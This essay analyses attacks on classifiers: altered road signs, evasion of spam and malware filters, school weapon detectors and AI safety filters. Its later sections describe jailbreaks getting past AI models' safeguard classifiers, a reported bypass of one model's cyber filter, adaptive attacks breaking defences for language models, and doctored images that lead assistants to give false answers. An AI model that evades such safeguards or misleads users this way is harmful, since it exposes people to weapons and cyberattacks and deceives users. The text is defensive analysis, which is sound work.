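A car that misses a stop sign can kill someone within seconds, whereas a phishing email that gets past a filter does no harm unless it also fools the person who reads it. But a phisher can send thousands of emails in an hour, while someone who puts stickers on stop signs to fool cars has to visit each sign. The worst outcome of a single error is therefore a poor guide to which attacks endanger the public most.

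### Six points of comparison

The table compares a typical attack on a road sign with a typical attack on a security classifier.

| | Altered road sign | Disguised file or message |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per error | Usually none, but possibly several deaths | Usually a small loss of money or data, but sometimes the shutdown of a whole organisation |
| Targets per attack | Vehicles that pass one place | Anyone the attacker can reach online |
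| Chance to test and retry | Slow, and each visit to the sign risks arrest | Cheap and easy to automate |
| Time to notice | Soon after a crash, but perhaps weeks if no car crashes | Anything from hours to months |
| Time to repair | One visit to replace a sign, but perhaps weeks to update a fleet | Often days for a known disguise |
| Can the harm be undone? | Not if someone dies | Often in part, through backups and refunds |

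Attackers seldom succeed on the first attempt, so the chance to retry matters a great deal. Lowd and Meek's more efficient search for a way past a spam filter took about 25,000 test messages, which a program can send unattended. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, needed more than two hours with each car to test a few patterns. Physical attackers can, however, test in private on a rented car, while the owner of an online filter may notice many test messages and block the sender.

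Misses are hard to notice in both settings because the classifier raises no alarm. A car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction leaves no evidence outside its own records. Antivirus products recognised the malware in Joyce and colleagues' collection only at a later scan.

Stopping one attack is much quicker than removing the weakness that allowed it. A road crew can replace a sign, but the next altered sign will fool the same model. Cylance corrected its scoring within days, but similar attacks probably remained possible.

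Digital harm is only sometimes easier to undo than physical harm. A bank can refund stolen money and a company can restore files from a backup, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again.

### A formula for expected harm

A simple product combines several of these points:

expected harm = exposures × chance of an attempt × chance of success × chance that backups fail × loss

An exposure is one occasion when the classifier has to decide, such as a message arriving or a car approaching a sign. Each chance is conditional on the previous step having happened. "Backups" are anything that could still prevent harm after the classifier makes a mistake, such as a driver who brakes. The other points affect the result indirectly, since retrying raises the chance of success, and slow detection and repair add exposures by letting the attack continue.

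All the figures in the next two examples are illustrative.

### One million messages a day

Suppose a filter checks one million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it misses 1% of the harmful ones, 10 get through. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it also blocks 999 of the 999,000 harmless messages. About half of the messages it blocks are therefore harmless, even though it classifies 99.9% of all messages correctly.

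Suppose attackers find a form of message that the filter misses 90% of the time, and all of them use it. The filter then lets through 900 harmful messages a day, 90 times as many as before, but its overall accuracy falls only to 99.8%. Someone who monitored only the blocked messages might think attackers were sending fewer harmful messages, because the number blocked would drop from 990 to 100.

Suppose one in ten missed messages gets past the backups and causes a $500 loss, and each false alarm costs $5 in wasted time.

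| | Ordinary day | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 900 |
| Expected loss from misses | $500 | $45,000 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 999 | 999 |
| Cost of false alarms | $4,995 | $4,995 |

On an ordinary day, false alarms do ten times as much harm as misses, so the owner has a good reason to make the filter less strict. But during the attack, misses do nine times as much harm as false alarms, so a filter adjusted for ordinary traffic may protect poorly against an attack.

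### One altered sign, then a whole fleet

In an earlier example, 100 vulnerable cars a day passed a stop sign with stickers, and one in 100 of them failed to stop. Suppose that one missed stop in 100 leads to a collision and that a collision costs $5 million. Every car meets the altered sign, so the chance of an attempt is 1:

100 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × $5 million = $50,000 a day

This is close to the $45,000 a day from the attack on the filter, but that total comes from about 90 losses of $500 among the filter's users every day. At the junction, one car a day would miss the stop, and the chance of at least one collision in 30 days would be about 26%. Most likely, nobody would be hurt, but a collision could kill people.

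The calculation also assumes that someone has already altered the sign. If the chance of finding stickers on a given sign on a given day were one in a million, the expected harm at that junction would fall to five cents a day. Phishers, by contrast, attack email filters constantly. The danger from road signs is currently low, probably mainly because so few people seem to want to make strangers crash.

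The harm can be much larger when a whole fleet shares a weakness. If people copied the pattern onto 200 signs with similar traffic, the expected harm would be two collisions, or $10 million, a day. But the cars would also miss 200 stops a day, so passengers or the police would probably report the problem quickly. The expected harm would total $20 million if the operator took the cars off the road after two days, and $300 million if nobody connected the collisions for 30 days.

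### When a digital attack kills patients

Ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files or systems until the victim pays, can cause physical as well as digital harm. In a hospital, the locked systems may hold patients' records and scans or control the supply of medicines.

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a database of ransomware attacks to records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Attacked hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%. If 30 in every 1,000 such patients would normally have died, that increase would raise the number to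 about 41.

An earlier working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describes the method. The researchers compared 163 hospitals affected by 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021 with hospitals in the same state but outside the local area, because neighbouring hospitals might be coping with diverted patients. Attacked hospitals tended to be busier and less rural than others, but no characteristic consistently predicted when an attack would come, which makes it more likely that the attacks caused the extra deaths. The effect was greatest in especially severe attacks, and many attacks caused little or no disruption.

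The harm can also spread beyond the target. About 4% of US hospitals suffered an attack in those years, but McGlave and colleagues estimate that one in four local hospital markets was affected. They found no increase in deaths among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals. The American Hospital Association (2023) describes a separate study of a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021. Two neighbouring emergency departments received more patients, including more stroke patients, and waiting times grew.

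The hospital studies don't prove that a fooled classifier killed anyone. McGlave and colleagues say that ransomware groups typically get in through phishing emails or known flaws in widely used software. A phishing email that fooled an employee may also have fooled a filter, but the hospital may not have had a filter capable of catching it, and exploiting a software flaw need not involve a classifier at all. The studies do establish how large the loss can be when an intrusion succeeds, so lives may depend on a security classifier that protects a hospital, even though it handles only files and messages.

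### Weapon detectors in schools

Some schools use software that searches camera images for guns. Two failures of one such system, Omnilert, in 2025 show the consequences of missing a gun and of reporting one that isn't there, though neither failure resulted from an adversarial example.

On 22 January, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot dead a classmate, wounded another and then killed himself. Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) reports that a school spokesperson confirmed the system had failed to detect the pistol. District officials said the student had been too far from the cameras, while the company's chief executive said the gun had not been visible, ABC17 News reported. If the gun was out of sight, the model had no image of it to misclassify, and a better model would not have helped.

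A student who survived the shooting has sued the company. According to WPLN, a Nashville radio station, the company blames the district's choice of cameras and notes that the same camera later raised an alert when police officers drew their guns. The district has since connected more cameras to Omnilert and added a second detection system in its middle and high schools.

The opposite error occurred on 20 October at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when the system mistook a student's empty crisp bag for a possible firearm. The student had finished the crisps after football practice and put the bag in his pocket. Minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, he told The Baltimore Banner.

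Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows that people caught the mistake before the police came. The alert appeared at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal nevertheless reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. The human check identified the false alarm but did not prevent the police response, so in the formula's terms both the classifier and the backup failed.

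Schools cannot avoid both false alarms and missed weapons by adjusting the sensitivity of their detection systems. The school safety consultant Kenneth Trump says in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) that turning it down reduces false alarms but risks missing guns and knives. The article covers detectors at school entrances as well as camera systems. Many districts report repeated false alarms from notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, officials tell students to hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through, so staff can more easily see what set off the sensors.

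Because guns are rare, even a fairly accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 students pass a detector on each of 180 school days, and it wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff would handle 1,800 false alarms a year. If one student brought a gun once that year, at most one alarm would be real. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms lead to alarm fatigue, in which people monitoring a system stop taking its warnings seriously. Trump, the consultant, also stresses that these detectors require a lot of staff and training.

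Guns are rare in schools, so it is hard for a school to judge how many its detector would miss. Evolv, which sells detectors for entrances, settled US Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had misrepresented how well some of its products worked. The company admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to change its marketing. It offered 65 school districts an early end to their contracts, and five accepted. Detectors do find weapons, though. In March 2026, one led Nashville police to a loaded handgun in a student's backpack, where it was hidden from ordinary cameras.

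### Filters that stop AI models from helping attackers

AI companies use security classifiers to check conversations and keep their models from helping with biological weapons and cyberattacks. An attacker tries to get past the model's safeguards with a prompt called a jailbreak, which serves the same purpose as a disguised malicious file. The classifiers handle only text or computer code, but a miss could cause very large physical harm.

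The danger grows with the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a web browser that lacked some of its usual protections, then 12 more to adapt it to the official version.

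### How much the filters catch

Anthropic trained its first filter of this type on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. In the company's tests, the filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of those that would otherwise have worked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filter also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is 19 extra refusals, an increase Anthropic noted was not statistically significant.

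*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which works in two stages. A simple linear classifier reads the values that the AI model calculates internally while it writes an answer. This adds almost no computation, because the model calculates those values anyway. The linear classifier sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more powerful classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation, and the filter combines the two classifiers' scores to decide whether to refuse. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

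| | Older design | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing, as announced | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals, as announced | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Refusals, measured the same way | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Serious weaknesses that testers found | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives refusal rates that imply an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first rate came from a small sample of conversations and the second from a month of real queries that the filter checked without blocking anything. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs on real queries, refusals fell by only about a third. At a rate of 0.05%, a service that handled 100 million queries a day would still refuse 50,000 of them.

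The improvement in security is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as serious if one technique obtained answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about 3.7 such weaknesses. If weaknesses occurred independently at that rate, the chance of finding no more than one would be about 12%. The new filter is probably harder to beat, but one discovery isn't enough to measure by how much.

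People have bypassed filters of this kind, including Anthropic's. But bypassing a filter can make the model's answers worse, much as disguising a malicious program can break it. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two known bypass techniques to a difficult science test, the model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. They cautioned that attackers could probably find techniques that harm the answers less.

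OpenAI published more detailed error rates in its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use other tools. The model's first filter checks only whether a conversation concerns biology. It caught 96.0% of biological content, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. A second model then checks for dangerous content. On a deliberately hard set of examples, it caught 83.8% of the content it should have blocked, but about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI said it had chosen to catch as much dangerous content as possible, even if that meant blocking some safe uses.

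Those results cannot show how often the second model makes mistakes in daily use. The hard examples included jailbreaks that had gotten past an earlier version, and ordinary conversations should be easier to classify. But dangerous requests are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so false alarms could still outnumber correct ones, as they do with school weapon detectors.

### Retrying, noticing and repairing

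A model's own training provides a separate barrier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. At those rates, an attacker making five independent attempts would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 93% chance against the older model. Real attempts are not independent, and the tests left out OpenAI's filters, but the calculation shows why a company has to limit retries, for example by banning accounts, as well as improve its model.

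If a filter misses one dangerous answer about biological weapons, the company may still have time to identify the user before any harm occurs. OpenAI's analysis suggests that someone trying to make such a weapon would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. Staff could close the account, but they could not take back information the user had already copied. Cyberattacks allow less time, since a model such as Astra can develop one in a day or two.

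Repairing a digital system can be quick but disruptive. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted foreigners' access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cyber filter. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and access resumed on 1 July. The new filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding than the old one.

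The bypass itself may have posed little danger. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. The harm therefore came mainly from 19 days without the model and from the stricter filter that followed.

Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the proposal, severity would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. These criteria match parts of the expected-harm formula. A bypass that works only once and reveals information any search engine would show adds little to the expected loss, even though it counts as a miss.

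### Why a company might block almost everything

Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. For biology, it made the margin so wide that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. A less capable model answered those queries, so a false alarm usually meant a worse answer rather than a refusal. Anthropic said it accepted the frustration this caused because misuse could be catastrophic, and because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

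A rough calculation makes sense of this choice. A filter should block a request when the expected loss from allowing it exceeds the expected cost of blocking it:

p × loss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

In the message example, a harmful message cost $50 on average after allowing for backups, and a false alarm cost $5, so the filter should block any message with more than about a 9% chance of being harmful. If a harmful biology request instead carried an expected loss of $1 billion, the filter should block any request with more than a one in 200 million chance of being harmful, which might include almost any question about viruses.

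The result depends on false alarms doing little harm, which may not be true in biology. Live-vaccine researchers have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, so their questions can resemble an attacker's. If a blocked request delays a treatment, the false alarm may also lead to deaths. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the filter on more detailed rules and reported that about 85% fewer biology queries went to the weaker model. It did not publish a miss rate for the new version. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development unless researchers obtain special access.

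## Is the remedy a stronger model or a safer system?

Engineers can respond to adversarial examples by training a model that is harder to fool, or by building a car or security product that stays safe when its model is wrong. Researchers have produced hundreds of hardened models over the past decade. The best still make many mistakes under attack, and they protect mainly against changes too small to see.

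### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to make its average loss on the training pictures as small as possible. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, does the same for the worst altered version of each picture:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

This is a minimax problem because it minimises a maximum. The part in square brackets is the attacker's task described earlier. The training program moves every colour value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any value that has changed by more than ε, and repeats. It then updates the weights so that the model labels the altered pictures better. With ten steps of search, each update takes 11 gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation.

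Suppose one set of weights gives an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary pictures and 4.0 on their worst altered versions, while another gives 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training would select the first set, while adversarial training would select the second even though it does worse on unaltered pictures.

### How strong the strongest models are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures this trade-off by reporting each model's standard accuracy, on unaltered images, and its robust accuracy, on the same images after a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each of three image datasets.

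| Pictures | Largest change to a colour value | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 steps in 255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 steps in 255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 steps in 255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Adversarial training works, since an ordinary model would misclassify almost every picture under these attacks. But an attacker could still fool the leading models on about a quarter of the pictures in CIFAR-10 and more than a third of those in ImageNet.

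The last column overstates how much standard accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design and found an average loss of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the pictures and the type of attack.

Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on unaltered pictures depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose an ordinary ImageNet model is right on 91% of unaltered pictures and none of the attacked ones. The leading robust model would make fewer mistakes overall only if attackers had altered more than about 16% of the pictures. The share of road signs altered by attackers is far lower. The share of altered messages reaching spam filters may well be higher, although these figures come from photographs and would not carry over directly.

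Progress has also slowed, and the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, three points above the previous record but slightly below the model in the table. Its experiments showed that more computing power and better training data would help, but only up to a limit. People also misread many of the altered pictures that the model got wrong. On such small pictures, a change within the bound can evidently alter what the picture shows, so some of the remaining errors are not due to flaws in the model.

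### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Robust accuracy on a leaderboard is an upper limit, since a better attack may find errors that the standard ones missed, and better attacks have often appeared. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), defences published at leading conferences regularly fail against variants of simple, already known attacks.

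Some of these defences, such as defensive distillation, only hid the gradient and left the errors in place. *The Attacker Moves Second* also reports that adaptive attacks wholly or largely broke 12 well-known defences for language models.

*MeanSparse* (2024), which describes the method behind the leading models in the table, reports a test of this kind. The method adds a step after adversarial training that suppresses small variations in the values a network calculates internally. Its developers designed an attack to get around this step and tried it on a small network. The step still produced a modest gain. Robust accuracy was 51.56% without it and, under the most effective attack, 53.56% or 55.26% with it, depending on the setting.

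Adaptive attacks used to take an expert days or weeks, which gave some protection to products few experts would bother to study. AI agents are reducing that protection. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as student exercises and 37% of those in researchers' original code. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the 37% figure is probably out of date.

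### What a guarantee covers

A model with certified robustness comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated bound will alter its label for a particular input. No later attack can overturn this, however clever it is. Yan and Yin describe one leading method, randomised smoothing. A classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and the system reports the most common label. A small change to the picture hardly affects the noisy copies as a group, so it cannot reverse a clear majority. The guarantee extends to this distance:

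R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the shares of copies that receive the most common and second most common labels. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of the copies "stop" and 10% "speed limit". Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. Stronger noise extends the guarantee only if the classifier can still recognise the sign. If doubling σ reduced the majority to 70% against 30%, R would fall to about 0.52.

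To compare a change with R, one squares the change to each colour value, adds the squares and takes the square root. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a result of 1, which exceeds 0.64. A black sticker on a white letter changes hundreds or thousands of values by nearly that much. For a change spread evenly over a picture 224 pixels square, the guarantee would cover less than half a step of brightness at each point. Researchers have also developed certificates for patches of limited size, but these too cover only the changes their designers specified.

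A certificate also does not show that the label is right. If the classifier has mistaken a snow-covered stop sign for something else, the certificate guarantees only that perturbations within the certified bound will not change the wrong label.

People who attack security classifiers seldom need to keep their changes small. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that someone trying to get a picture past a copyright filter can simply rotate it.

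### A case where small changes matter

Robustness to invisible changes would still help against one recent attack. Many people now ask AI assistants to check whether a photograph is genuine, compare products or judge whether a post is acceptable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) slightly altered pictures so that an assistant perceived something different from what the user saw. One assistant told a user that a drug that can harm an unborn child was generally safe in pregnancy.

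The team used a basic technique from the previous decade to calculate the changes on publicly available image models, and relied on those changes also working on their targets, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make assistants misidentify people or accept forbidden images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

This attack can mislead the user only if the picture looks ordinary, because a visible change would warn them. It therefore comes close to the compelling example that Gilmer and colleagues looked for in 2018 and did not find, an attack that requires an unnoticeable change. Training an assistant to refuse harmful requests would not prevent it, since the assistant is honestly reporting what it perceives. A more robust vision model would address the cause. Until one exists, users can reduce the risk by checking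 important answers against a source that does not depend on the picture.

### When two layers are better than one

A safer system needs something other than the model to catch the model's mistakes. How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails on the same inputs:

chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses what A missed

Suppose 1,000 malicious files reach two detectors, A and B, which each miss 10% of them. A misses 100. If B's errors are independent of A's, B misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of the files get through. If B misses 60 of the 100, 6% get through. If B makes the same mistakes as A, all 100 get through, as they would with A alone.

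When attackers are involved, detectors are unlikely to fail independently, because a disguise developed against one often works on another. Joyce and colleagues collected malware that about 70 antivirus products had all initially missed. If each product had independently missed half of all new malware, the chance of all 70 missing a particular file would have been less than one in a billion trillion, so their errors coincided strongly. A second detector is more useful if it relies on different information, such as what a program does when it runs instead of what its file contains.

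Designers also have to decide what the system should do when its layers disagree. Suppose a car uses several independent sources to detect stop signs. Each source misses 10% of real signs and reports a sign at 1% of places that have none.

| The car stops if | Real signs missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| Its only source reports a sign | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two sources reports a sign | 1% | About 2% |
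| Both of two sources report a sign | 19% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sources report a sign | 2.8% | About 0.03% |

If a car stops when either of two sources reports a sign, a hiding attack becomes harder but an appearing attack becomes easier, because the attacker has to create a false sign in only one source. Requiring both sources to report a sign has the opposite effect. With a third source, the car can resist both attacks better, provided the sources' errors are independent.

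### Maps and sensors

A map is a good second source for permanent road signs because stickers cannot change it. If the map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when its camera reads "speed limit 45". The map can also help the car spot an implausible sign, such as a 5 km/h limit on a motorway. But Evtimov and colleagues doubted that maps were enough, because a car that ignored every sign missing from its map would ignore temporary signs at roadworks. A more cautious design would use the map to add stops but not to cancel them.

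Adding different kinds of sensor helps more with detecting obstacles than with reading signs. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and radar does so with radio waves, so either may still detect a pedestrian whom a printed pattern hides from the camera. Lidar can measure the shape of a sign but is poorly suited to reading what is printed on it, and a second camera would capture the same stickers as the first.

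An attacker can also fool a car that combines cameras with laser sensors (LiDAR), as Yulong Cao, Ningfei Wang and colleagues showed in their 2021 paper *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They altered an object's shape rather than printing a pattern on it, because shape affects both the camera's picture and the laser's measurements. They searched for a shape that would make the combined system miss the object, then 3D-printed it. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several kinds of object and methods of combining the sensors. In a simulator, a car running an open-source driving system hit the object in every test.

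Those attackers knew how the target system worked and did not test a commercial car, but their result still weakens the assumption that camera and lidar errors are independent. Adding a sensor rules out some attacks, such as flat stickers that hide an obstacle, and makes others harder to design.

### Checks over time and caution at junctions

A car can compare what it detects now with what it detected a moment ago. A stop sign should not become a speed limit sign as the car approaches, and something labelled a pedestrian should not move at 60 miles an hour. When labels conflict, the software can slow the car and keep the object's past positions. Uber's system discarded the past positions of the woman in Tempe each time it relabelled her.

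These checks work against attacks that succeed only intermittently. A pattern that produces the same wrong label from every distance looks consistent. If the car also stores signs in memory, it may keep a false one after the pattern has stopped working. Waiting for frames to agree also delays the car's response. At 30 miles an hour, a car that needs ten matching frames, at 30 frames a second, travels about 4.5 metres before it responds.

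A car can drive cautiously without recognising the sign. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour, but less than 4 metres from 15 miles an hour. If it slows to 15 miles an hour at every junction where it cannot confirm that it has priority, it has a good chance of stopping for cross traffic even after misreading a stop sign. The attacker has not altered the approaching vehicles, so detecting them is a largely separate task from reading the sign.

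This kind of caution would slow traffic, and drivers behind may not expect the car to slow down. A false sign on a fast road would remain a problem, because braking there can cause a collision. But the caution would also protect people when a sign has fallen over or snow has covered it. For altered stop signs, that makes it more worthwhile than a classifier that resists only small changes.

### Limits, updates and human review

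Security companies can limit how often an attacker tries. With a limit of 100 test messages a day per account, Lowd and Meek's search of about 25,000 messages would take 250 days from one account. Someone with 250 accounts could finish in a day, so the company also has to detect accounts run by the same attacker.

Query limits do nothing against an attacker who tests privately on a purchased copy or relies on transfer. Hendrycks and colleagues think it may be practical to defend a model that has not been publicly released against attackers who can make few or no queries. Keeping a detector on the company's own servers therefore has some security value, though the attacks on commercial AI assistants show that secrecy alone is not enough.

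Fast updates shorten the time that each disguise works. They work best when the company also looks for variants, since a fix for one attack can leave similar ones working, as happened with Go-playing AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest defences that keep adapting while in use, but attackers could then feed them misleading data.

Human reviewers can catch tricks that no model has learned to recognise, but there are never enough of them to examine everything. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in one month. At two minutes a page, checking them all would take about 306 hours, roughly a month's full-time work for two people. The model must also send reviewers the right cases, which requires its confidence to be calibrated. When it reports 70% confidence, it should be right 70% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues note that models are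 often overconfident, and that calibration is hardest on data unlike the training data, which is the kind attackers use.

### What the rules require

None of the main laws and standards sets an adversarial test that every car or security product must pass. The closest provision is in the EU's AI Act, where the European Commission's *Article 15* requires technical measures for high-risk AI systems to address adversarial examples "where appropriate". It defines these as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

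The article names the risk and requires a response, but it specifies no attack to test against and no minimum robust accuracy. Companies must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not explicitly require them to include accuracy under attack. It leaves room for both remedies, since it allows companies to achieve robustness through backups and fail-safe plans. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from robustness to natural changes in the data. The distinction matters for testing because a classifier that can read snow-covered signs may still misread signs with stickers on them.

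Article 15 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as remote face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

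Even then, the article will not apply directly to self-driving cars, because the Act leaves vehicles mostly to their own legislation. The European Commission's *Article 109* requires officials to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write certain new rules for approving vehicles. Many security classifiers may fall outside the article too. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so a malware detector at a power station would not be high-risk on that ground.

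UN Regulation 155, which the EU and many other countries apply to new vehicles, requires manufacturers to assess the cyber risks to each type of vehicle and test whether their protections work before the vehicle goes on sale. The regulation's list of threats includes tampering with the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. It does not mention adversarial examples, so a manufacturer has to test its vehicles against altered signs only if its own assessment identifies them as a relevant risk.

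ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives carmakers guidance on unsafe behaviour caused by errors in AI components. It covers safety more than security, and it is voluntary, so carmakers don't have to run adversarial tests under it unless a regulator or customer demands compliance. NIST's 2025 taxonomy is also voluntary. It describes adversarial attacks in far more detail than either regulation and discusses adversarial training and randomised smoothing as defences, but it is meant to give engineers and regulators a common vocabulary and contains no test for a product to pass.
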